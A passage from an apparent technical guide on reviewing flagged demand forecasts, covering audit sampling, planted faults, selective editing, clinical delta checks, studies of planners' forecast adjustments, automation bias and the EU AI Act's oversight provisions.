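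The retailer should therefore mark every item that sold out or had an unplanned discount. Leaving these items out of the analysis would remove many of the worst forecasts. If an item sold out, its recorded sales are the minimum demand could have been, and the date it sold out allows a rough correction. If the 110 kettles lasted 20 days of a 30-day month, demand for the full month would have been about 165 at a steady rate.

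### Auditing the forecasts that nobody reviewed

The most direct way to count missed errors is to review an audit sample. At a threshold of 2.23 there are about 9,632 unflagged forecasts, of which 85 are faulty, or 0.88%. A sample of 300 contains 300 × 0.0088 = 2.6 faults on average. The chance that it contains none is

(1 − 0.0088)^300 = 0.07

About one audit in fourteen would find no missed errors. If there were more than about 96 missed errors, an audit of 300 forecasts would have less than a 5% chance of finding none, so a clean audit is still evidence that there are no more than that. But the true number is below 96, so a clean audit doesn't show that the rule catches nearly all errors.

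A larger sample narrows the range. The table shows what the retailer could conclude if it found about as many faults as expected:

| Forecasts audited | Faults found | Estimated missed errors a week | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 96 | 20 to 280 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 87 | 40 to 165 |
| 1,700 | 15 | 85 | 48 to 140 |
| 6,900 | 61 | 85 | 65 to 109 |

Estimating the number of missed errors to within roughly 50% takes a sample of about 1,700, which would take six weeks to audit at 300 a week. Estimating it to within 25% takes about 6,900, or 23 weeks. Pooling weeks assumes that the fault rate stays about the same, and the retailer should count a lasting fault only once.

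At $20 a review, the two audits cost $34,000 and $138,000, less about $400 for each fault they find. That is a lot to pay for fine-tuning the threshold, since total costs hardly change between 2 and 2.5. The audit is more valuable as a test for a kind of fault nobody has thought of. If it showed that 300 faulty forecasts a week were being missed, the retailer would be losing $150,000 a week on them and would need to find out what they had in common.

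Auditors' mistakes matter more here than in the ordinary review. If they wrongly call 1% of sound forecasts faulty, a sample of 300 produces three false reports of faults, which is more than the number of real faults. A second reviewer should therefore check every fault the audit reports, which takes little time because there are so few. Finding faults the auditors missed takes longer, because someone would have to go through the whole sample again.

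### Sampling more heavily just below the threshold

To decide whether to lower the threshold, the retailer needs to know how many forecasts just below it are faulty. About 200 forecasts a week fall just below the threshold, with standardised revisions between 2 and 2.23, but a simple random sample of 300 would include only about six of them.

The retailer could instead review all 200 for four weeks, which would cost about $16,000. In the main example, this would find about 32 faults in 806 forecasts, or 4%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 5%. Since a review breaks even at 5%, the threshold is about right. If 10% of these forecasts were faulty, the retailer should lower the threshold.

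A mixed sample has to be weighted. Suppose the retailer audits 100 of the 202 forecasts just below the threshold and 200 of the other 9,430. Each forecast in the first group represents 2.02 forecasts and each in the second represents 47. If the audit finds four faults just below the threshold and two elsewhere, the estimate is

4 × 2.02 + 2 × 47.15 = 102

Without weights, six faults in 300 would suggest 193 missed errors, nearly twice as many.

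Heavier sampling near the threshold makes the estimate of total missed errors slightly less precise, because it leaves only 200 audits for revisions below 2, where 77 of the 85 missed errors are. A retailer that wants both the total and the number near the threshold should budget for two samples.

### Planting faults

The retailer can also create faults itself and count how many the rule flags. It copies a past week's input data, introduces a fault, such as counting bottles as cases, and runs the forecasting system on the copy. Altering the input is better than altering the forecast directly, because the forecasting method may reduce the fault's effect. The duplicated sales file, for example, doubled the kettle's recorded sales but raised its forecast by only 20%.

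Planting faults gives precise estimates with little work. If the retailer plants the same kind of fault in 200 separate items and the rule flags 160 of them, the estimated hit rate for that kind of fault is 80%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. An audit would need many thousands of reviews to be as precise.

The overall hit rate depends on how common each kind of fault is. Suppose the rule flags every change of units, 30% of duplicated files and none of the unrecorded decisions to drop a product. If these make up 50%, 30% and 20% of real faults, the overall hit rate is 59%. If the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, it is 29%. Only an audit of real forecasts can show which mix is more accurate, and planted faults include only the kinds that the person planting them thought of.

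Planted faults can also test the reviewers. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)*, a review of work on laboratory errors, describes an experiment in which researchers altered half of a set of blood results from a diabetes trial. A statistical model scored 0.79 at telling altered results from genuine ones, and the best laboratory expert scored 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If the retailer's auditors are no better at spotting faults, their count of missed errors will be wrong no matter how many forecasts they review.

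### A study of automated purchase orders

Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025), in *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, studied a similar choice at a large manufacturer of materials-handling equipment, where software recommended purchase orders and planners could adjust them. The researchers trained classifiers (models that sort cases into categories) on four years of these records to predict when a planner would improve an order. Orders that a planner was unlikely to improve could then go through automatically.

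This approach automated about 84% of the recommendations and kept three times more of the planners' improvements than random automation. Random automation at that rate would keep 16% of the improvements, so if "three times more" means three times as many, the classifiers kept about 48% and lost the rest.

Improvements were rare in an earlier version of the study, which Imdahl (2023) presented in the slides *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*. The slides list 3.5% for the "adjustment decision" and 40% for the "decision evaluation" without defining either term further. These figures probably mean that planners adjusted 3.5% of recommendations and that 40% of those adjustments improved the order. If so, neither figure is an error rate for the software. Imdahl also reports that the classifiers automated more than 70% of orders, that planners adjusted 5.9% of the rest, and that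 47% of those adjustments were improvements.

On that reading, and if the rates are comparable, 10,000 recommendations would work out like this:

| | Planners review all 10,000 | Planners review 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustments | 350 | 177 |
| Improvements | 140 | 83 |
| Adjustments that did not improve the order | 210 | 94 |

The classifiers lose 57 improvements but also prevent 116 adjustments that wouldn't have helped. Counting only the lost improvements would make automation look worse than it was.

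Imdahl's rule for setting the classifier's threshold closely resembles the retailer's. Let p be the value of an improvement, s the cost of a case that the planner does not improve, and c the cost of the planner's time. At the best threshold, the ratio of non-improvements to improvements is

(p − c) / (s + c)

With the retailer's figures of p = $400, s = $0 and c = $20, the ratio is 380 / 20, or 19 to 1, which gives the same 5% break-even probability as before.

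The final version also counts what the classifier learns from each review. The classifier needs new verdicts for retraining as products and suppliers change, but planners give no verdicts on the orders that automation lets through. If the classifier wrongly learns that planners never improve orders for a certain part, those orders stop reaching planners, and no later record corrects the mistake. Imdahl and colleagues therefore treat a review as worth more than the improvement it produces. For the retailer, if each verdict were worth $5 in better decisions later, the net cost of a review would fall from $20 to $15. The break-even probability would drop to 3.75% and the threshold to 2.08, which would add about 120 reviews a week.

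The classifiers kept their predictive performance over time, even though they no longer received the outcomes of automated orders and the data changed substantially. This is encouraging, but the study covers orders at one company, not changes in forecasts. The classifiers also learn from what planners improve, so if planners routinely overlook a kind of fault, the classifiers will learn to let it through. Random audits with careful reviewers would still be needed to find it.

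### Selective editing in official statistics

Statistical offices and clinical laboratories have measured what happens when staff check only some of the values they receive. These values measure something that already has a true value, such as a business's turnover or the sodium level in a blood sample, so staff can often confirm an error by asking the business again or repeating the test. Their methods can be applied to forecasts, but their error rates can't.

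Selective editing means checking the survey answers that could distort the published figures most. Like the Hidiroglou–Berthelot formula, it gives more weight to large amounts, but it also takes account of how each answer affects the final estimate. *Selective Editing Using Contamination Model* (2022) describes the usual structure:

score = difference from the predicted value × sample weight × suspicion

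The sample weight is the number of businesses that one respondent represents. Suppose a shop reports a turnover of 60 against a prediction of 100, represents 50 shops, and has a 50% chance of being wrong. Its score is 40 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,000. A factory that reports 1,000 against a prediction of 100, represents only itself, and has a 90% chance of being wrong scores 900 × 1 × 0.9 = 810. The shop should be checked first, although its figure is much closer to the prediction. Like the retailer's q × L, this score multiplies the probability of an error by the damage it would do.

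The same study found that expressing suspicion as a continuous value worked better than expressing it as a yes or no. A retailer that multiplies the loss from a fault by a yes-or-no flag treats a 5% chance of a fault like a 90% chance. The method is in practical use. In *Selective Editing in Python*, a guide from the UK's Office for National Statistics, the score reflects how much editing a response would affect the estimates.

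Offices choose the cut-off by replaying an old survey in which staff checked everything. They pretend that staff had checked only the highest-scoring answers, leave the others as reported, and see how far the final estimate moves. Ilves, in *Probability Sampling Approach to Editing*, gives the measure:

relative pseudo-bias = (estimate after checking q% − estimate after checking 100%) / standard error of the fully checked estimate

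Here q is the percentage of suspicious answers that staff check. Suppose the fully checked total is £1,000 million with a standard error of £20 million. If checking the top 5% gives £1,030 million, the pseudo-bias is 30/20, or 1.5. If checking the top 20% gives £1,004 million, it is 4/20, or 0.2, and most users would not notice the difference. It is called "pseudo" because the fully checked figures may contain mistakes too.

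The retailer can copy the method but should add up the losses instead of the signed errors. In a national total, an answer that is 50 too high cancels one that is 50 too low. But a kettle forecast that is 50 too high and a toaster forecast that is 50 too low leave the retailer with too many kettles and too few toasters.

The estimate also needs a period in which people checked every case, or a random sample large enough to replace one. Household finance surveys have an advantage here because staff traditionally revised them case by case, according to *A Score Function to Prioritize Editing in Household Survey Data* (Forteza and García-Uribe, 2025), which uses machine learning to decide which cases to edit first. Checking every case is expensive, but it shows whether there were errors in the cases that a score would not have flagged.

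### Delta checks in clinical laboratories

A delta check compares a patient's new test result with the previous one. If the change exceeds a limit, the laboratory holds the result until someone reviews it. Laboratories introduced delta checks in the 1970s largely to find samples labelled with the wrong patient's name.

Flag rates can be far higher than theory suggests. Hong, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, replayed four weeks of results for 17 tests at a South Korean hospital, including 491,699 pairs from inpatients. They calculated limits from the variation of the analysers and the normal variation within a person:

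limit = 2.58 × √2 × √(analyser variation² + within-person variation²)

For sodium the two variations are 1.05% and 0.60%, which gives a limit of 4.4%. If results followed a normal distribution and patients were stable, about 1% of pairs would exceed the limit for any test. These are the shares of inpatient pairs that actually did:

| Test | Hospital's existing limits | Calculated limits | Calculated limits, ignoring pairs within the normal range |
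|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.9% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Potassium | 1.8% | 9.3% | 5.2% |
| Cholesterol | 8.7% | 13.2% | 2.3% |
| Glucose | 2.5% | 35.3% | 34.9% |

Inpatients are often far from stable, and their glucose can change with meals, illness and treatment. A retailer that calculated its threshold from quiet weeks would make the same mistake. However, the replay measured only the workload. Hong and colleagues did not determine which results were wrong, so the lower flag rates may have meant more missed errors.

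Precision is low in practice. *Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017) covers 6,541 alerts from 49 laboratories, grouped into 4,505 testing episodes. The laboratories found a problem with the testing in about 5% of episodes, most often interference from substances in the blood, contamination or clotting. Only 12 episodes (0.3%) involved a mislabelled sample. In 55.8% of episodes, the laboratory reported the result without change or comment.

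Ford (2015) interviewed two of the researchers for a pathology magazine and reported that the median laboratory had three alerts per 1,000 tests, with rates ranging from 0.3 at the 10th percentile to 8 at the 90th. Investigations of potassium alerts found a testing problem 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% for creatinine. One limit policy for all tests would therefore waste effort on creatinine, just as one threshold for all products wastes effort on cheap ones. A tenth of the laboratories left about 80% or more of their alerts uninvestigated, so even some flagged results had no verdict.

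Ford reports that 23.8% of the testing problems involved the previous sample, yet laboratories checked the current sample 36 times more often than the previous one. A planner who finds nothing wrong with a flagged forecast should therefore check the reference value it was compared with before recording a false alarm, in case the error is there.

Missed mix-ups are harder to count, because a laboratory seldom learns about a mix-up that raises no alarm. A rough calculation suggests that delta checks miss most of them. At three alerts per 1,000 tests, 6,541 alerts correspond to about 2.2 million tests, or about 220,000 samples if each sample had ten tests. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 1 sample in 1,000 contains another patient's blood. That would mean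 about 220 mix-ups, but the laboratories found 12. These figures come from different sources, and the ten tests per sample is an assumption, but most mix-ups would have gone undetected even if the figures were far off.

To measure the hit rate, researchers swap results between patients. *Optimized Delta Check Rules for Detecting Misidentified Specimens in Children* did this for 57 tests. The most accurate limit for each test had an accuracy between 0.50 and 0.81, and the hit rate fell quickly as the limits widened. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, tested their limits on 43 reports already known to be wrong. A retailer can likewise test its limits on past incidents, although these are mostly faults serious enough for someone to notice.

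Combining several tests detects mix-ups much better than using one. Sürmeli and colleagues started with 799,721 samples from a German hospital and swapped results until about half of the usable pairs were mix-ups. A model that used changes in only three blood-count measures scored above 0.90 on F1, which combines precision and hit rate. The most useful measures were the average size of red blood cells and how much that size varies. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, from Croatia, likewise advises laboratories to use delta checks for tests whose results vary much less within one person than between people, because another patient's blood is likely to stand out.

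The score of 0.90 still needs correcting for how rare mix-ups are. If precision and hit rate were both 90% on data split evenly between mix-ups and correct samples, the model would wrongly flag 10% of correct samples. With one mix-up per 1,000 samples, fewer than 1% of the flagged samples would be mix-ups. A laboratory would need a stricter cut-off, which would catch fewer mix-ups.

Delta checks may also reveal faults that affect many results at once. Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, tracked the share of creatinine results that exceeded the delta check limit and compared it with a separate threshold, because large changes in one patient after another may mean that the analyser is at fault. The retailer could likewise track its weekly share of flagged forecasts, since a sudden rise across many products may point to a broken data feed even when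 no single forecast looks absurd.

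## What reviewers add and what they get wrong

A flag prevents a loss only if the planner finds and repairs the fault in the forecast. Reviewing a sound forecast takes the planner's time, and it can also make the forecast worse if she changes the number. The main example assumed that planners repair 80% of the faulty forecasts they see and never damage a sound one. A real retailer has to measure both the repair rate and the average harm that a review does to a sound forecast.

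Planners can use outside knowledge well in one review and make a needless change in another. The same planner might approve a forecast of 1,000 cases of bottled water because a heatwave is coming, then cut a sound kettle forecast by 5% because it feels high.

### What planners do to forecasts

Most of the evidence comes from companies where planners may change any forecast, whether or not a rule has flagged it. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In three of them, planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Increases were much less likely to help than cuts.

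An earlier working paper by the same team gives more detail. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, counted 66,068 forecasts, of which planners changed 19%. Three manufacturers, of medicines, food and household products, changed between 61% and 92% of theirs. A retailer changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another. It had little choice, since its four forecasters faced more than 26,000 forecasts a week, according to Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. (They put the share changed at 75%, which can't be a share of all the forecasts and probably describes the manufacturers.)

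These are the results for the manufacturers, where a smaller change is one below the company's median for that direction:

| Planner's change | Smaller changes in the right direction | Larger changes in the right direction | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | 55% | 74% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Cut | 63% | 79% | 46.9% | 26.6% |

Small increases were therefore little better than chance. The average error rose after increases mainly because about a third of them were in the wrong direction, and these raised the error by 44 percentage points on average. Increases that went in the right direction but too far raised it by only 8 points. The typical increase did no harm, as the median error fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%.

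Fildes and Goodwin report that all the changes together lowered the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points. Average error fell by about 20 points on the 3,392 cuts but rose by about 10 points on the 4,013 increases. Fildes and Goodwin blame the rise on optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They suggest larger changes do better because making one takes some nerve, so planners usually wait for solid information.

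The retailer's forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than what the shops would probably sell. Their increases doubled the average error from 32% to 65%, but a retailer can't measure the harm from such changes until it has checked that its planners and its software are forecasting the same thing. Telling planners to forecast likely sales may not be enough. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports an experiment with 313 people, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. A high target for keeping items in stock led them to forecast higher sales, especially during promotions, although the target doesn't affect what customers want to buy.

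"Size" in these studies means how far the planner moved the forecast, not how far the software had moved it since the previous run. The results suggest that a planner who opens a flagged forecast and wants to raise it by 3% should usually leave it as it is, but they don't show that the software's large revisions deserve review.

### Evidence from newer systems

Better software hasn't removed the pattern. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied 30 million daily forecasts for products in the shops of a large European retailer (a grocer, according to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*). Planners changed about 5% of the forecasts. Half of the changes were improvements, but on average the changes did not make the forecasts more accurate. Large increases were common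 and often inaccurate, while large cuts were rarer and generally better.

One cause was double counting, in which planners raised forecasts for a discount or warm weather already included in the software's forecast. When they had information that was unavailable to the software, such as news of a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance that a change would help rose above 70%, according to KLU.

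*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Increases were again more likely to do harm, while cuts usually helped, particularly large ones. The paper found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information that the software lacked. Results also vary a great deal between companies. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier version of this work, report that the rate of improvement ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across the datasets, so a retailer can't use a published average to estimate how often its own reviewers will improve forecasts or how much harm they will do.

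*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) separates the direction of a change from its size. In two case studies with more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions, planners were good at choosing the direction and at judging how far to cut a forecast, but poor at judging how far to raise one. A retailer could therefore let the planner decide whether to raise the kettle's forecast and let the software calculate the increase from earlier promotions.

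Incentives, as well as optimism, influence the changes reviewers make. *Human-machine interaction in order decisions* examined about 180,000 order decisions at an equipment manufacturer and found that planners tended to depart from the software's recommendation in the direction that suited their own incentives.

### Comparing forecasts with and without planners

Records of planners' changes have a weakness: planners choose which forecasts to change. Random assignment avoids it. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, ran a 50-week experiment with 1,888 products that a consumer-goods multinational sold through a Chinese online retailer. Software alone forecast 873 of them. Forecasters could intervene in two of the six steps of the process for 746 products, and in all six for the remaining 269. The experiment thus varied how much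 people took part, not how far they moved each number. The average errors, relative to actual demand, were:

| Products and horizon | Software alone | People in two steps | People in all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

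Full involvement halved the long-range error for established products and doubled it for products launched within the previous six months. The fifteen forecasters all had more than four years' experience, so inexperience doesn't explain the larger error for new products. Revilla and colleagues think people can draw on past patterns when a product has a history but mistake noise for a signal when it has none.

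The figures need some caution because they come from the last week of the experiment, in April 2020, when the pandemic had made demand unusual. Also, if new products were spread evenly across the three groups, only about 70 had full human involvement. Still, the experiment gives a retailer good reason to measure harm separately for new products.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a second field experiment, in which a chain of spare-parts shops let its merchants override the forecasts used by its stock software for some items but not others. Overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele list 17,476 items and 24 merchants in the paper's web appendix. In the groups of items for which they give figures, merchants overrode 72% to 82% of forecasts, and the average change was between 12% and 17%.

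The gains came almost entirely from valuable items. If the results held across the whole range, the 10% of items with the highest margins would supply about two-thirds of the net gain, and the top 20% nearly all of it. Overrides significantly reduced profit on items between the 20th and 40th percentiles by margin. This supports giving valuable items a lower threshold, because planners' attention to them seems to be both better and worth more.

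### Why an informed planner can still do harm

Kesavan and colleagues also work out when a change helps. Let the software's error be its forecast minus demand, with a variance of σ². The planner adds a change with a variance of τ². The new error is the sum of the two, so

new variance = σ² + τ² + 2 × covariance of error and change

The change helps only if the covariance is below −τ²/2, which means the planner has to move against the software's error often enough to make up for the noise she adds. Dividing by στ shows that the correlation must be below −τ/(2σ).

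If the software's errors have a standard deviation of 20 units and the planner's changes have a standard deviation of 10, the changes reduce the error variance only when the correlation between the two is below −0.25. At a correlation of −0.5, the variance falls from 400 to 300, but at −0.1 it rises to 460, even though the planner knows something useful. In the spare-parts experiment, the changes added a variance of 2,361, but their covariance with the software's errors was −2,065. The covariance counts twice, so the total variance fell by 1,768.

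By definition, the planner has nothing to add to a sound forecast, so her changes are uncorrelated with its error. If she changes it anyway, with the same standard deviation of 10 units, the error variance rises from 400 to 500. With normal distributions, the average absolute error rises from about 16.0 units to 17.8. At $5 per unit, a planner who habitually adjusts sound forecasts can add a little over $9 per forecast, about half the $20 cost of the review.

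### Looking at a fault and missing it

The field studies provide less evidence about the repair rate because nobody labelled which forecasts were faulty. Experiments on people who check AI output come closer to measuring it, but most involve tasks such as programming, so applying their results to planners is an inference.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or defective in a way that didn't show. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread that evidence. A duplicated sales file could fool a planner in the same way, because the rise in sales looks plausible and checking that the chart is smooth won't reveal the duplication.

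*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most experiments in this area use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their actual jobs. A planner who knows her products may do better than a volunteer in an experiment, or worse at the end of a working week.

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists over-reliance, reduced awareness of the situation and loss of skill among the side effects of AI support. Over-reliance seems to contradict the field studies, in which planners interfere too much, but one explanation covers both. Fildes and Goodwin observed that people readily find a reason for every movement in a sales graph, including random ones. A planner who thinks of a reason why sales will exceed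 the forecast stops looking and raises it. She approves a faulty jump in the same way, once she has thought of a reason for it.

False alarms probably make matters worse. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If planners responded that way to a list with 31% precision, choosing flags at random, they would repair about 25% of the flagged faults instead of 80%. This extrapolates from a laboratory task with frequent alarms, and planners can do better than random. But some real reviewers do neglect flags, like the laboratories that left most of their delta-check alerts uninvestigated.

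Rare faults are also easier to overlook. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in pictures resembling baggage X-rays. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. If the same holds for forecasts, flagging helps planners notice faults as well as saving them time, because it raises the share of faulty forecasts among those they review from 2% to 31%. At a threshold of 1.5, the share would be only 10%.

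Auditors of unflagged forecasts are more likely to miss faults than reviewers of flagged ones, because fewer than 1% of unflagged forecasts are faulty. If auditors missed 30% of those faults, they would estimate about 60 unflagged errors a week instead of 85. Planting a few faults in each audit sample would show how many the auditors miss.

Long lists also tire reviewers. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, and that people approve the later ones without scrutiny. This is an anecdote, but a retailer can check its own log for the pattern in an afternoon. Fatigue is another reason to review the highest-ranked forecasts first.

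A system's accuracy can also be a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's. On 10,000 forecasts, that difference would be 960 reviews.

### Putting both quantities into the cost rule

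If reviewing a sound forecast does an average harm of h, the cost rule says to review when

q × r × L > c + (1 − q) × h

With the retailer's figures of c = $20 for a review and L = $500 for an unrepaired fault, a repair rate r of 50% and no harm, the break-even probability q is 20 / 250, or 8%. A harm of $10 raises it to 30 / 260, or 11.5%. These are the best thresholds and their weekly costs:

| Repair rate | Harm per sound forecast reviewed | Break-even probability | Best threshold | Flags | Total cost |
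|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0 | 5.0% | 2.23 | 368 | $61,200 |
| 80% | $10 | 7.3% | 2.42 | 261 | $63,100 |
| 50% | $0 | 8.0% | 2.46 | 244 | $77,900 |
| 50% | $10 | 11.5% | 2.63 | 186 | $79,000 |

When review is weak, for example because planners miss half the faults, the retailer should raise the threshold under the rule and reserve review for the forecasts most likely to be wrong. Each review costs as much as before but catches fewer faults on average. A manager may want to lower the threshold to give planners more chances, but that would add forecasts that are less likely to be faulty than any already on the list.

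If a longer list also makes planners less careful, the threshold should rise even when the repair rate is still good. Suppose every 50 extra flags a week lower the repair rate by one percentage point. With 115 faulty forecasts on the list, a one-point drop means 1.15 fewer repairs and loses $575, or $11.50 for each extra flag. Each extra review then costs $31.50 instead of $20, and the best threshold is about 2.4.

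Raising the threshold does little to make up for weak review, though. If the repair rate is 50%, going from 2.23 to 2.46 saves the retailer only about $550 a week, while restoring the repair rate to 80% would save nearly $17,000. If planners needed 40 minutes per forecast instead of 20 to reach 80%, the best threshold would be 2.56. The total cost would then be about $66,500, still $11,400 less than with quick reviews that miss half the faults. So the retailer should set the threshold to suit its current reviewers and focus on improving the reviews.

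Better review matters even more to an organisation with a fixed limit on faults, because it must make up for weak review by flagging more forecasts, and there are soon too many to review. At a threshold of 2.23 and a repair rate of 80%, about 108 faulty forecasts a week remain unrepaired. At a repair rate of 50%, the retailer would have to review about 7,000 forecasts a week to keep to that number.

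The retailer can estimate how often its planners repair faults by planting some in the review list and counting the repairs. Fifty planted faults give an estimate with a standard error of about six percentage points. To measure the harm from planners' changes, it can use the software's original number for a random few of the flagged forecasts they changed, then compare their costs with those of the rest. Repairs of obvious faults, such as bottles counted as cases, should stand even in the random group.

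### Four ways to improve review

**A flag should state its reason.** "Up 900%; recorded units differ from the product list" gives a planner somewhere to start, unlike a red triangle. Direct evidence for this is thin. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024) recommends showing planners which factors drive a forecast, and prompting them to think again when a model predicts that their change won't help, but it is an opinion piece by someone who works for a software company. The best argument, from *Looks Fine to Me*, is that if people fail because they run generic checks, a flag should name the specific check to run.

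A flag can also show how past changes of the same kind turned out. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, tested this on people choosing between an AI forecast and a planner's revision. When participants saw only an overall rate of improvement, they were too optimistic about the revisions. Breaking the rate down by direction and size made them use the guidance more, but only when the rates differed clearly. It is therefore more useful to show "Planners' increases of this size have helped 40% of the time" than an average for all changes.

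**Planners should see which inputs changed.** If the kettle's forecast has risen by 30 units, the display should show that 26 come from a new promotion and 4 from recent sales. This would prevent the double counting that Khosrowabadi and colleagues found at the grocer. But more information isn't always better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking AI agents' work. Participants missed small but important errors when they used a long display of every step. A clearer display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

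Faster review is useful because it lowers c. But planners can feel more confident without being more accurate, so a new screen should be tested by counting the planted faults they catch rather than by asking their opinion of it. Results from forecasting experiments are also mixed. Fahimnia and colleagues report one study in which promotional information of unclear value made forecasts worse. In another, a statistical forecast that already included the promotion's effect almost removed bias and cut random error by 20%. The display should show the calculated effect of each input and leave out the sales team's hopes for it.

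**Reviewers should make their own estimate before they see the forecast.** A planner who writes down 105 before she sees the software's 1,000 can't easily persuade herself that 1,000 is reasonable. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. The study used three designs to force people to think, one of which made them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but they didn't eliminate it, and participants liked them less. The effect may differ for planners.

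Independent estimates take time and are themselves noisy, so the planner should use hers to decide whether to investigate, not to replace the forecast. For cheap items, a range may be enough. The retailer could reserve full estimates for its most valuable items and a random sample of the rest, which would also show how good its planners' judgement is.

**Every decision needs a recorded reason.** Fildes and Goodwin recommend that planners never change a forecast without recording an explicit reason. In their survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies kept such records, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. A short list of codes works better than an empty text box: wrong units, missing promotion, duplicate data, wrong reference, no fault found. The retailer can then see that changes coded "missing promotion" usually help, while those coded "looks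 high" don't.

Records alone may not change people's habits. Fildes and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which people kept making unnecessary changes even though the screen showed them that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Having software correct the bias may work better. In the 2025 pooled study, a procedure that removed the usual bias from planners' changes improved their forecasts. Light-touch forecasting takes much of the work away from planners. It performed about as well as more traditional methods, and in an online experiment it cut the time people spent on planning by 38%.

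Automatic correction needs one exception, for changes coded "wrong units". If a planner cuts a forecast from 1,000 cases to 100 to fix a units error, software that has learned to shrink large changes might restore half the error.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

For some forecasting systems, human oversight is a legal duty. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be in proportion to those risks. The overseers must be able to:

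- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

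These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers a forecasting system only if its purpose is high-risk. A model that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay is normally covered, because Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness. So is AI used as a safety component in running the electricity supply. A system that forecasts kettle sales is not covered, even if planners review its output.

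Where the article applies, it doesn't generally require a person to check every output, so review by exception can be part of the oversight. It also sets no minimum hit rate or repair rate. But a provider would struggle to call oversight effective if reviewers approved nearly every planted fault, even if they had an override button.

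## Slow drift, sudden shocks and other ways a threshold stops working

A threshold that suits the retailer in January may be nearly useless by June, however well its planners review the flags. Forecasts can drift in steps too small to trigger a flag, and a single event can trigger thousands of flags in one night. The retailer's staff can also weaken the threshold by resetting the reference forecast, smoothing the forecasts or replacing the model.

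### Steps too small to flag

Suppose the retailer flags any forecast that has changed by more than 10% since last week. In September it forecasts December sales of 100 kettles. It is also moving its shops to a new till system, about one shop in twenty each week, and the new tills send every sale to the forecasting system twice. The December forecast rises by about 4% a week. After ten weeks it has reached 148, but it has never been flagged because no weekly change came close to 10%.

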